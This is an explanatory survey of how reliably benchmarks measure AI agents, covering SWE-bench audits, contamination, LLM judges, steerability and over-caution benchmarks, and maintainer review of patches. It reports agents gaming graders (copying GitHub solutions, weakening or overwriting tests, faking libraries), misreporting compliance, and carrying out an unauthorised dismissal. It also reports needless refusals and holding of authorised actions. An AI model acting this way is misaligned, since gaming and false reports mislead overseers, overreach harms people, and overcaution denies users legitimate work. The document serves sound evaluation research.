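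### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI found evidence of this on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped create. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models' limitations explained the remaining failures. Its audit, reported in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), covered 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported.

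The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details of the human solution that a correct patch did not need. For example, one Pylint task asks for type hints to appear in diagrams, and its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description doesn't mention. A working patch that gives the function another name fails before any test can run. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. One SymPy pull request fixed three bugs, and the tests cover all three, but the description given to the agent mentions only one.

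The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. That is still well above the 5% to 10% error rate that Epoch AI had previously estimated, and it is large compared with the 19% of tasks that the best model was failing.

Some models passed the faulty tasks anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from Django, needs a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

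This is an example of contamination, in which a model sees a benchmark's tasks or solutions, or material that reveals them, during training. To find out how common it was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce parts of some task descriptions or solutions. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini recited a fix with its exact line numbers when given little more than the task's ID. Because GPT-5 had the solutions and could have revealed them, another model checked the worst cases for leaks.

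A remembered patch may still work, so its pass is not false. The mistake is to treat the score as a sign of how the agent would do on code it has never seen. Contamination also makes strict tests more misleading. If a test requires a name that nobody could guess, mostly the models that remember it will pass. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder cases of contamination.

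### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

On SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks, the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of this benchmark too. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two reviews of those tasks followed:

- Investigator agents worked in each task's repository, where they could run the tests and study how models had failed. They did this several times per task, and a researcher then made the final judgment. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
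- Five experienced engineers examined each task and formed an opinion before they saw the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. It sorted the problems into four types, which do not all affect scores in the same direction. The examples below are the Pylint task and three that Dan, Da and colleagues found while repairing the benchmark (*SWE-Bench Pro V2*, 2026).

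| Fault | Example | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests import a function by a name the agent has no reason to choose | Lowers them |
| Underspecified prompt | The tests expect an app's name without its `.app` ending, but the instructions don't say to remove it | Lowers them |
| Low-coverage tests | A cache that stores nothing passes, because the tests only check how it handles errors | Raises them |
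| Misleading prompt | The instructions say a function receives an `Element`, but the test gives it a `Document` | Usually lowers them |

When a task's tests contradict its instructions, they can also fail correct work and pass incorrect work. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a task whose tests require an old bug that made the operator "is not one of" behave like "is one of". The tests therefore fail an agent that implements the operator correctly and pass one that repeats the bug.

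Three of the four faults lower scores, but that doesn't show that SWE-Bench Pro scores were too low overall, because false passes are harder to find. Nobody has a reason to investigate a pass. The engineers saw only the tasks that the filter had flagged, yet they chose low coverage as the main problem more than twice as often as the investigator agents did (9.4% of the benchmark, against 4.1%). The LessWrong post, which covers 100 random tasks, lists lenient tests among the most common faults. In one task, users should be able to register without an email address, but both tests supply an address. The post relies heavily on Claude's reading of the tasks, so its count is less reliable than its examples.

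The repaired benchmark gives better evidence about false failures. Dan and colleagues, of Scale AI and Reflection AI, repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. Together, the repaired and discarded tasks make up 66% of the original benchmark, but this figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 30% because 223 of the repairs changed only grading files. The team did not rewrite tests to suit the instructions. When an engineer added a missing requirement to the instructions, a colleague who had never seen the task or its solution wrote a patch from the new instructions alone, and the team kept the repair only if that patch passed.

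On the repaired tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4%, and the weakest of 11 systems scored 87.2%. Dan and colleagues also looked at 27 tasks with repaired instructions. Every agent they had tested on the original versions failed 18 of these, and all the leading agents now solve 15 of those 18. Many of the old failures therefore came from missing information. But the scores don't show that agents have mastered this kind of programming, because the repositories are public and the models may have memorized the solutions.

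### Passing without doing the work

Agents can also find the answer during the attempt. Dan and colleagues report that a leading model with internet access copied the human solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it passed. With GitHub blocked, it passed only 237 of those tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

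An agent that can change the tests, or the software that runs them, may be able to pass without solving anything. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives SWE-Lancer as the most extreme case, because an agent could overwrite the benchmark's tests and score 100%. Real agents sometimes do milder versions of this. On *TensorBench* (2026), which grades code without hidden tests, LLM judges searched 1,393 runs for weakened tests, new tests that pass whatever the code does, and patches that change nothing of substance. They found enough of these in runs by Qwen3 and Gemini 3.1 that the paper treats the models' pass rates, 22.1% and 31.7%, as loose upper limits on the share of tasks they completed.

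Hidden tests do not prevent every such trick. When agents in the study by Dan and colleagues could not download a library, they occasionally built a fake one outside their patch. With the fake in place, the patches passed the tests in the agent's own container, but they failed when the team applied them to a fresh copy.

An agent can sometimes pass a task by doing nothing. In τ-bench, 38% of the airline tasks are requests that the agent should refuse, such as a change to a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The grader compares databases, and a correct refusal leaves the database unchanged. Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent that returns empty replies therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% passed by an agent running on GPT-4o. The average over all the tasks doesn't show that the empty agent never helps a customer.

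### How reliable are LLM judges?

An LLM judge has no tests for an agent to overwrite, but it can misread the work. Benchmark designers usually check a judge by having people grade a sample of the same work. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of verdicts on which the judge and a person agree, but this can be high by chance. If an agent meets 75% of its criteria, a judge that marks every criterion "met" without reading the work will agree with a careful person 75% of the time.

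Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two graders would agree if each kept their own share of "met" verdicts but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is what the judge that always says "met" would get. On *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for designing software specifications, a single judge's verdicts matched people's on 89.9% of 852 criteria. Chance agreement was about 61%, so kappa was 0.74.

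A judge's measured accuracy also depends on which people it has to agree with. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies in which raw agreement with experts ranged from 66% to 96%. One judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time. On *HealthAdminBench* (2026), which covers administrative work in healthcare, human reviewers agreed with the judge as often as with one another, 93.3% of the time. That is about as good as a judge can do when the reviewers themselves disagree, but the sample was 60 pieces of work, all by one model.

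High agreement on each criterion does not guarantee the right verdict on a whole task, because small errors add up over many criteria, such as OctoBench's 33 checks. Suppose a judge has an independent 90% chance of being right about each of ten criteria. It would pass about 35% of flawless attempts and 4% of attempts that missed one criterion. If half of an agent's attempts were flawless and half missed one criterion, its full-pass rate would appear to be 19% instead of 50%.

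Real judges can do better than this because their mistakes cluster in the same tasks, and because some judge the whole task separately. On iOSWorld, Jang and colleagues found that their judge agreed with people on 86% of criteria (κ = 0.69) and 89% of whole tasks (κ = 0.77). Its errors on criteria were balanced, with 79 too lenient and 69 too strict, so they would largely cancel out in an average. That doesn't correct the verdicts on individual tasks, and the judge still disagreed with people on about one task in nine. Because agreement on criteria can differ so much from agreement on whole tasks, a benchmark that reports full-pass rates should measure its judge's agreement on whole tasks.

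### A judge that overrated newer models

A judge that works well on today's agents may not work on future ones. The best evidence comes from the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects in which people decide whether a client would accept the agent's work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that because human grading is expensive, the Center's researchers built an automated judge, an agent that opened the files in real applications and compared them with a professional's work. They adjusted its strictness until it accepted about 3% of the work of four older models, close to the 3.3% that people accepted, and then tried it on two newer models.

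| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

These figures imply that the judge accepted at least 12% of the GPT-5.5 projects that people rejected, even if it also accepted every one that people accepted. For the older models, it can't have accepted much more than 3% of the rejected projects, so its false-pass rate rose about fourfold or more. Because people reject most of the work on this benchmark, even a low false-pass rate can produce more false passes than there are good projects.

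The judge was still useful for comparing models because its ranking closely matched the human one (rank correlation 0.90). The Center for AI Safety suggests that it failed because checking this work takes the same skills as doing it. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make the attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that it delivered. The 3D model supposedly shown in the picture was crude and misshapen, but a judge would have to open it in the right program to notice. Newer models may simply be better at producing work that looks finished.

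In *Autorubric* (2026), two LLM judges graded three research agents and agreed least about the strongest (κ = 0.40) and most about the weakest (κ = 0.65). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because kappa tends to be low when nearly all the verdicts are the same, as they may be for a strong agent. But it is another reason to recheck a judge against human graders whenever much better models appear.

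### Audits and public reviews

Audits differ on whether false failures or false passes are more common, partly because they examine different sets of tasks. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified started from tasks that a model had failed, so it was bound to find mostly false failures. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of agents that revive old software, reports 28 defects in its own graders. Of these, 24 caused false failures and two caused false passes. In all but one case, the researchers had at first blamed the model.

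*Veritas* (2026) ran flawed work through the official graders of six benchmarks and found that the graders erred mostly by passing work they should have failed. In τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, the graders for 33 of 146 tasks accepted work that was nearly correct but still wrong, and the database comparison for another 24 accepted an agent that did nothing. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the graders for six of the 66 tasks accepted output that reviewers judged defective. Those six tasks are worth nine percentage points, about three times the gap between the agents in first and third place, although the audit does not show that any of those agents gained points this way.

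Running code is the surest way to confirm a defect. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) required this in its audit of 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection used for training. To prove that a test was too strict, an agent had to write a different patch that followed the instructions and show that the test rejected it. To prove that a test was too weak, the agent had to find a case that exposed a fault in a patch.

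Audits that only read the tasks can cover far more of them, but with less certainty. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, had an agent read 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It flagged major problems in 25.7% of them, including 14.1% of coding tasks and 20.6% of tasks for agents and tool use. On Terminal-Bench 2, the method found 14 of 21 problems that the maintainers had fixed independently. People reviewed 11 further findings and judged eight fully correct, so the 25.7% is a rough estimate. Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2 by nearly 10%. Some of that rise could have come from removing tasks that were merely hard, which an auditor may be more likely to flag.

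It is cheaper to prevent defects than to find them later. Zhu and colleagues wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for this purpose. It has three parts:

- Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if, and only if, it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Designers should keep the answers out of the agent's reach, clear away files left over from earlier attempts, and run a reference solution to prove that the task is possible.
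- Outcome validity means that the grader passes an attempt if, and only if, the agent completed the task. Designers should check that tests cover unusual cases, that state checks include things that shouldn't change, and that any LLM judge agrees with people.
- Reporting covers what the designers tell readers, such as known flaws, their likely effect on scores, statistical uncertainty and the scores of simple baselines.

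Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten well-known benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. On KernelBench, weak tests had inflated the share of correct programs by about 31 points. On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, later changes to websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the web browser section and lowered one agent's score there by 28 points. The checklist also helped the team repair CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark whose grader had counted some attacks as successful if a certain command appeared in a log, even if the command had not run.

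A checklist only helps if designers use it, and they have little reason to publicize their own mistakes. Epoch AI therefore publishes independent reviews. In its review of OSWorld, it estimated that about 10% of the tasks had serious errors, a rate it called typical of many benchmarks. It also found that agents could do about 15% of the tasks using only a command line, although the benchmark is meant to test their use of a screen and mouse. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the latest round of reviews had rated one benchmark "Verified" and three "Flawed", and that four others lacked enough published information to judge.

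These ratings can change as agents improve. In June 2025, Brand and Denain called SWE-bench Verified one of the best public tests of coding agents, and Epoch AI now rates it "Flawed". Many of its faults hardly mattered when agents failed most tasks through their own mistakes, but they matter much more when the best agents fail only a fifth.

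## How is the steerability of an agent assessed?

Steerability is how well an agent's behaviour follows instructions, standing rules and corrections without unwanted side effects. Benchmarks test four different abilities under this name. A manager who asks an agent for a report on sales by region would need all of them:

- Following the initial instruction: the report covers the regions and dates that the manager asked for.
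- Keeping standing rules throughout: the agent never sends customer data outside the company, although the request doesn't mention that rule.
- Adapting to a change midway: when the manager writes "leave out Norway" after an hour, the agent takes Norway out of the totals as well as the table.
- Improving work in response to feedback: when the manager wants a shorter introduction, the agent shortens it and leaves the figures alone.

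Even an agent's initial instructions can be hard to follow. *AGENTIF* (2025) tested models on 707 instructions from 50 real agent applications, with about 12 constraints per instruction. The best model at the time followed fewer than 30% of the instructions perfectly.

An agent can be good at finishing tasks but hard to steer. If someone who lacks the authority to dismiss an employee tells it to do so, it may close the accounts, file the paperwork and announce the departure without a mistake. It would pass a benchmark that measured only whether the dismissal went through. An agent can also follow every rule and accept every correction but be unable to write a decent report.

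Recent scores suggest that the two abilities are at least partly separate. On the leaderboards published with Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Sonnet 5.5 score about the same on office work governed by a company handbook (49.8% and 47.7%). But on legal work, where the agent has to figure out what a client needs and finish the job, Claude scores 26.8% and Gemini 13.8%. The comparison is rough because the handbook tasks also require the agent to complete some work, and the legal tasks require legal knowledge.

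### Goals and outputs as vectors

A pass/fail score doesn't show whether an agent changed too little or changed the wrong thing. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) separate these errors in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* by treating the user's goal and the model's output as points in the same space. Their dimensions are reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, each measured from the text and scaled from 0 to 1.

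Let z₀ be the original text, z* the user's goal and ẑ the model's output. The steering error is the distance between the goal and the output, |z* − ẑ|. It has two parts:

miscalibration = error along the requested direction / |z* − z₀|

orthogonality = error at right angles to that direction / |ẑ − z₀|

Miscalibration measures how far the model undershot or overshot the change the user wanted, relative to the size of that change. Orthogonality measures side effects as a share of the total movement.

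Suppose a text has a reading difficulty of 0.2 and a formality of 0.3, and the user wants a difficulty of 0.6 with no change in formality. The model returns a text with a difficulty of 0.5 and a formality of 0.7. It is 0.1 short on difficulty and 0.4 too formal, so the steering error is √(0.1² + 0.4²), or about 0.41. The user asked for a change of 0.4 in difficulty, so miscalibration is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. The text moved by √(0.3² + 0.4²), or 0.5, so orthogonality is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8.

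A model that returned the original text unchanged would have almost the same steering error, 0.40, but its miscalibration would be 1 and it would have no side effects. The user would have to tell this model to make the change, whereas they would have to tell the first model to undo the formal language.

Chang and colleagues applied this method to 2,048 requests to rewrite texts. Larger models were better calibrated, with median miscalibration falling from 0.67 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.46 for a 70-billion-parameter one. Side effects, measured as orthogonality, hardly improved, and the larger model still had a median of 0.72. When asked to make a text harder to read, it usually made the text more formal too, and it did worse on requests that went against this tendency, such as "harder to read but less formal".

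More detailed prompts didn't solve the problem. Training a small model directly on the steering error cut its average error from 0.30 to 0.12 in a simplified version of the task, but average orthogonality barely changed, going from 0.15 to 0.16. This is partly because the untrained model had copied the original text in 13% of cases, which is an easy way to avoid side effects.

These experiments tested text rewriting in a single reply, not agents, and the models are now old. An agent's side effects are also much harder to list as dimensions, because they can involve any file, message or record the agent can access. Benchmarks for agents therefore tend to count particular kinds of damage. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), which covers email, calendars and customer records, reports how often an agent takes an unintended harmful action, such as emailing the wrong person. In March 2024, GPT-4 took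 such an action on 26% of tasks and completed 43%. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 did so on 2.5% and completed 89%. Completion rose as harmful actions fell on this benchmark, but *RealControlBench* (2026), which tests steering methods based on models' internal workings, found that gains in the target behaviour can come with losses in accuracy.

### Standing rules in HANDBOOK.md

Most of the rules for a job aren't in the request. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents follow a long company handbook while doing ordinary office work. Each of the 65 tasks takes place in a simulated company with files and other services, usually including email and chat. The request is short, such as to deal with the day's unread emails according to the handbook. Experts adapted the handbooks, which are 20 to 124 pages long, from real policies in finance, HR, insurance, logistics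 or medical billing. The team changed names, thresholds and procedures for every task so that an agent can't rely on a version it has seen before.

Programs check 824 criteria, about 13 per task, and 28% of them concern prohibited outcomes. In one task, the agent must schedule exit interviews for three people leaving a university. The calendar starts with 283 events and must end with exactly 286, and the mailbox must still contain its original seven messages. Counts like these catch many side effects that nobody predicted, but a count alone would miss an agent that moved an existing meeting.

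The headline score is a full-pass rate, so avoiding prohibited actions is not enough on its own. Panavas and colleagues also report a score that forgives one missed criterion:

| Model | All criteria met | At most one missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (maximum effort) | 21.9% | about 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (default) | 18.9% | about 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.5% | about 32% |

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 do equally well on the strict score, but Claude's failures more often missed only one criterion. Panavas and colleagues say, however, that this criterion was frequently a control, such as an approval or a hold, and that a company that tolerates one violated control per job in effect has no controls. A more useful version of the score would pass a job with one missing output but fail any job with a prohibited outcome.

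The agents found the relevant rules but still failed to follow them. In one task, the handbook allows only two named people to authorise a dismissal, and a vice president who is not one of them orders one by email. GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in every attempt the researchers examined. In one attempt, it searched for written authorisation from the two named people, found none and went ahead. In a finance task, Claude Opus 4.8 noticed a suspicious approval for a $7,500 item and looked up who had posted it. It then mistook the junior analyst, who had approved their own expense, for the finance controller.

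Agents also reported that they had followed the handbook when they hadn't. Under one handbook, agents must not ask an insurer to authorise treatment if the patient's lab results are more than six months old. Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted a request with results that were one day too old. It never opened the lab file, whose name included the date, and then reported that it had strictly followed the procedure. A manager who relied on that report would have no reason to correct the agent.

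In some tasks, the handbook's author changes the procedure by email and the agent should follow the email, so always obeying the handbook would not be enough. The vice president's order is a good test because the agent has to work out who has the authority to change a rule.

In July 2026 the best score was 36.2%, by Claude Fable 5. Gemini 4 Neon, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 now share the lead at 52.3%, according to Surge AI, the company that made the benchmark. Scores have risen fast, but the best agents still break or miss something in nearly half of their attempts. Results are similar in coding, where the best agent on OctoBench met every check in 28% of tasks. Panavas and colleagues recommend enforcing the most important rules with ordinary software that blocks forbidden actions.

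### Changes of mind during a task

A correction in the middle of a task is harder to follow than the same information at the start, because the agent has already acted on the old request. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested this with InterruptBench, which has 165 web tasks such as shopping or comparing routes on a map. A language model rewrote each original request as a flawed request and a later message that repairs it. The message is an addition that supplies a missing detail, a revision that corrects a wrong one, or a retraction that drops an unnecessary constraint. Together, the flawed request and the message mean the same as the original request, so the original grader still works.

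The message arrives when the agent has taken 60% of the steps that it took in an earlier, uninterrupted attempt. The agent then carries on from wherever it is. For comparison, the researchers also graded attempts in which the message never arrived. The table gives success rates for the best model and the weakest, calculated from the paper's counts:

| Change | Claude Opus 4.5, no message | Claude Opus 4.5, message | Mistral Large 3, no message | Mistral Large 3, message |
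|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 13% | 55% | 8% | 22% |
| Revision | 2% | 54% | 2% | 18% |
| Retraction | 30% | 52% | 13% | 19% |

Both models benefited from the messages, but Claude benefited far more. In one example, the agent has to compare the walking and driving times to a university, and the user adds that the trip starts from a place called Randyland. An agent that handles this well changes the starting point on the map, recalculates both routes and reports the difference. In the failed attempt, the agent left the old starting point in the form, so its answer was for the wrong trip.

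The retraction results show a weakness in the benchmark. Each message was supposed to be necessary, yet Claude got the right result in 30% of tasks without the message. Either the extra constraint didn't affect the answer or the agent ignored it.

A larger problem is that no attempt started with the complete request. Claude failed almost half of the tasks even after the message, but some of them may have been too hard for it under any instructions. Subtracting the 55% from Claude's success rate with the full request at the start would isolate the effect of the interruption, but the study did not measure that rate.

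Zou and colleagues also measured how efficiently the agents adapted. After an addition, Claude Opus 4.5 had completed about 50% of the tasks within ten actions and 55% within 30, so when it recovered, it usually did so quickly. Additions changed the average number of actions by less than one for every model, but they increased the amount of text the models wrote by between 3% (Mistral Large 3) and 44% (Claude Haiku 4.5). These comparisons are with agents that never received the message, and so were working on a different request. Claude Opus 4.5 took about four fewer actions with a revision than without one, but this doesn't show that it adapted efficiently, because without the revision it may have kept looking for something that wasn't there.

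In another experiment, three messages each corrected part of the flawed request. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 42% of the tasks after all three, compared with 52% to 55% after a single message that corrected everything. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did about as well with three messages as with one. Correcting a request in parts may therefore lower completion rates for some models, although the flawed requests also differed between the experiments.

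The effect of timing is less certain. Claude Opus 4.5 did better with late interruptions than with early ones (57% against 47%), and the paper concludes that smaller models do worse when interrupted late. But its table gives identical results for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 at three of the four interruption points, on all five websites. This looks like a copying error, so at least one of those models' results is probably wrong.

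### Revising existing work

*AgentIF-OneDay* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 104 everyday tasks, and 22 of them test what it calls iterative refinement. In one, the user supplies a floor plan for an event and a spreadsheet of requirements, such as which tables must be near each other. The agent has to rearrange the plan to meet all of them and keep it readable. An LLM judge adds points for requirements met and subtracts points for serious errors, and the score is the result as a share of the maximum. These are the scores of four commercial agents from December 2025:

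| Agent | All tasks | Refinement tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | 0.645 | 0.646 |
| Genspark | 0.635 | 0.681 |
| ChatGPT-Agent | 0.626 | 0.689 |
| Minimax-Agent | 0.562 | 0.717 |

The agents' ranking on the refinement tasks is the exact reverse of their overall ranking. With only 22 tasks, the gap of 0.07 between the best and worst agents could easily be luck, and the judge agreed with people on only 80% of criteria. The variation in Minimax-Agent's scores is stronger evidence. It scored 0.72 on refinement but 0.51 to 0.53 on the other two kinds of task, where it had to carry out a detailed procedure or infer unstated rules from a document. Someone who chose an agent by its overall score might therefore pass over the one that is best at editing.

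The floor-plan task tests editing more than responding to feedback, because the agent starts from the user's draft and there is no back-and-forth. DeliverBench is closer to ordinary collaboration, because its simulated clients comment on the agent's own submitted documents.

### Needless holding back

An agent could avoid every prohibited action by refusing to act or by asking for permission at every step, but it wouldn't be much use. Some benchmarks can't detect this fault. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) points to a metric that credits an agent only if it completes the task without breaking any policy, so an agent that refuses authorised work gets the same zero as one that crashes.

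One benchmark counts both how often models hold back authorised actions and how often they allow unsafe ones. Each of its 106 scenarios describes an action that an agent is about to take, such as sending a payment, and the evidence available. The model must decide whether to proceed or hold, and asking for approval counts as holding. The right answer is to proceed in 56 scenarios and to hold in 50. Across 30 combinations of model and reasoning setting, models wrongly held 28.1% of the authorised actions and wrongly allowed 1.0% of the unsafe ones.

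Some scenarios come in pairs. In one scenario, which resembles Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent unlawful debt notices to people on benefits, the agent is about to send 12,400 notices although a legal review has found the method unlawful. All 30 combinations correctly held off. In the matching scenario, the agent has one notice to send, and signed records confirm the legal basis, the person's eligibility and due process, but 24 of the 30 combinations wrongly held off. All 30 wrongly held off in a scenario about raising a customer's credit limit, despite signed checks for fairness.

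The 28.1% is only a rough estimate, however. In 17 scenarios, the software had automatically added a risk warning after finding certain words in the text. Without these scenarios, models wrongly held 19.4% of authorised actions. When Serdar and Mertayak used the majority view of three human raters as the answer key, the figure rose to 41.1%. Wrongly allowed actions stayed at or below 1.25% in both cases, so the finding that models wrongly hold actions more often than they wrongly allow them is much more secure than the size of the difference. Even that finding might partly reflect the choice of scenarios, because nobody checked that the authorised actions were as easy to judge as the unsafe ones.

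The instructions may also have encouraged the models to hold the debt notice. They tell the model to ask a human only when an action is materially risky, but the examples of risk include actions that are "external", "sensitive" or "costly". A debt notice is external and sensitive even when it is lawful, so some models may have held it to follow the instructions, which is not really a failure of steerability. Serdar and Mertayak used only one version of the instructions, so they can't tell how much the wording mattered.

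More capable models were not reliably better at this. The highest accuracy, 92.8%, came from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, with minimal reasoning. With more reasoning, it wrongly held 30% of authorised actions, up from 14%. The models in the study all date from before June 8, 2026, and none carried out any actions, so the results may not reflect how current agents behave at work.

According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, evaluators reported that Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, mistaking science questions for dangerous requests about biology or cybersecurity. Ruby on Rails (2026) describes a coding benchmark in which the same model failed all three attempts at a task worded like a security report. Its successor, Claude Fable 5.1, fixed every problem in the report. In cases like these, a low pass rate may reflect caution more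 than a lack of skill.

Needless holding matters more when risky actions are rare. Serdar and Mertayak cite Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission requests. If users would authorise 930 of every 1,000 proposed actions, an agent with the benchmark's error rates would needlessly hold about 261 of those 930 and allow less than one unsafe action. At half a minute per approval, the user would lose a little over two hours. That time would be well spent if it prevented a large payment to the wrong account, but not if it prevented only a badly named file.

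### Unclear requests and simulated users

SteerBench-Work gives the model enough information to decide, but requests at work often leave something out. Serdar and Mertayak describe another benchmark, UnderSpecBench, which gives coding agents deliberately vague instructions. Between 56% and 68% of runs crossed at least one boundary, for example by changing the wrong thing or more than the user wanted. Agents may be too cautious when the evidence is clear and too bold when the request is vague, though the two benchmarks are too different for a firm conclusion.

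A good response to a vague request is often a question, and HiL-Bench, which Serdar and Mertayak also describe, scores the questions. It combines the share of an agent's questions that were useful (precision) with the share of the missing facts that it asked about (recall):

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If five facts are missing and the agent asks ten questions, four of which each cover a different missing fact, its precision is 40%, its recall is 80% and its Ask-F1 is 53%. An agent can't get a high Ask-F1 by asking about everything or by never asking.

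An agent should sometimes disagree with the user. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes two tests by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. In one, the user pastes in an error report and writes only "fix". In the other, the user blames the wrong part of the program, and the test checks whether the agent notices the mistake or pursues it fruitlessly. Obeying the user literally would be poor steerability here, because the user wants a working program. But before a grader can score this, someone has to decide what the user intends, and reasonable people may disagree.

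Simulated users avoid some of this difficulty because they have a fixed goal, and they are cheap and repeatable, but they may be unusually easy to work with. The messages in InterruptBench are short and correct, and each arrives at a set moment. Real users may contradict themselves, correct the wrong thing or fail to notice a mistake until much later. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the InterruptBench messages and also got the best results, so it may have had an advantage in understanding them. HANDBOOK.md has no simulated user, and its agents are instructed not to ask questions, although a new employee with a 100-page handbook would probably ask several.

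In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) asked people to get a model to reproduce one of its earlier outputs. This let the researchers study real users while knowing their goal. The model could certainly produce the target, so any failure had to come from the difficulty of steering it. All the image and language models they tested did poorly. In a similar experiment with agents, people could try to get an agent to recreate a finished spreadsheet or web page.

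Users also need a chance to steer the agent. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that a steerable agent should recognise the important choices in a task and show them to the user before making them. A benchmark that sends corrections on a schedule doesn't test whether an agent does this, because the corrections arrive whether or not a user would have noticed they were needed.

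Nor does a pass rate reveal how much human effort went into a completed task. Suppose a task takes a person T minutes alone. With an agent, they spend s minutes giving instructions, checking and correcting, and the result is acceptable with probability p. If it isn't acceptable, they do the task themselves. The expected time is

s + (1 − p)T

so the agent saves time only if s is less than pT. For a one-hour task and an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, the limit is 48 minutes. An agent that needs ten minutes of attention saves 38 minutes per task on average, while one that needs 50 minutes wastes two, although both complete 80% of their tasks. InterruptBench counts the agent's actions and the text it writes, but with simulated users it has no way to measure s.

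## Would maintainers merge code that passes the tests?

One way to find out whether passing patches are good enough to merge is to have maintainers, instead of test scripts, grade the agents' patches on a benchmark's tasks. The agent, harness and tasks stay the same, so any difference in the results comes from the grader. METR has done this twice, on a small scale in 2025 with its own researchers standing in for maintainers, and on a larger scale in 2026 with real maintainers.

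### Fifteen patches and no merges

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) covers 18 issues from two large open-source projects, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib-js and three from the Python testing library Hypothesis. The issues came from METR's trial of how AI affects developers' speed, so the researchers knew that the projects' own developers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours per issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the same issues in a basic harness and passed all of the human developers' tests in 38% of attempts, plus or minus 19 percentage points.

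The researchers then reviewed one patch for each of 15 issues and judged whether the project could merge it without substantial extra work. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. None was mergeable. The table shows how many patches had each type of problem:

| Problem | Patches that failed the tests | Patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 11 of 11 | 1 of 4 |
| Too few tests of its own | 10 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
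| Documentation missing or below standard | 8 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
| Formatting or typing errors | 8 of 11 | 3 of 4 |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 7 of 11 | 2 of 4 |

Two of the issues needed no documentation. Every patch had at least three of the five problems. Apart from faults in core functionality, the problems were about as common in passing patches as in failing ones, but only four patches passed, so a real difference would be hard to detect.

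One issue was a request for a function that cuts a piece out of a text by counting visible characters, so that an emoji made up of several codes counts as one. The agent's function passed all 26 tests and does the same job as the human-written one. But it is longer, checks its inputs needlessly and doesn't use an existing stdlib-js function for counting characters, much as GPT-4 Turbo's patch for Requests duplicated existing code. The patch also needed more tests and better documentation. METR estimated that a person could fix the patch in 15 minutes.

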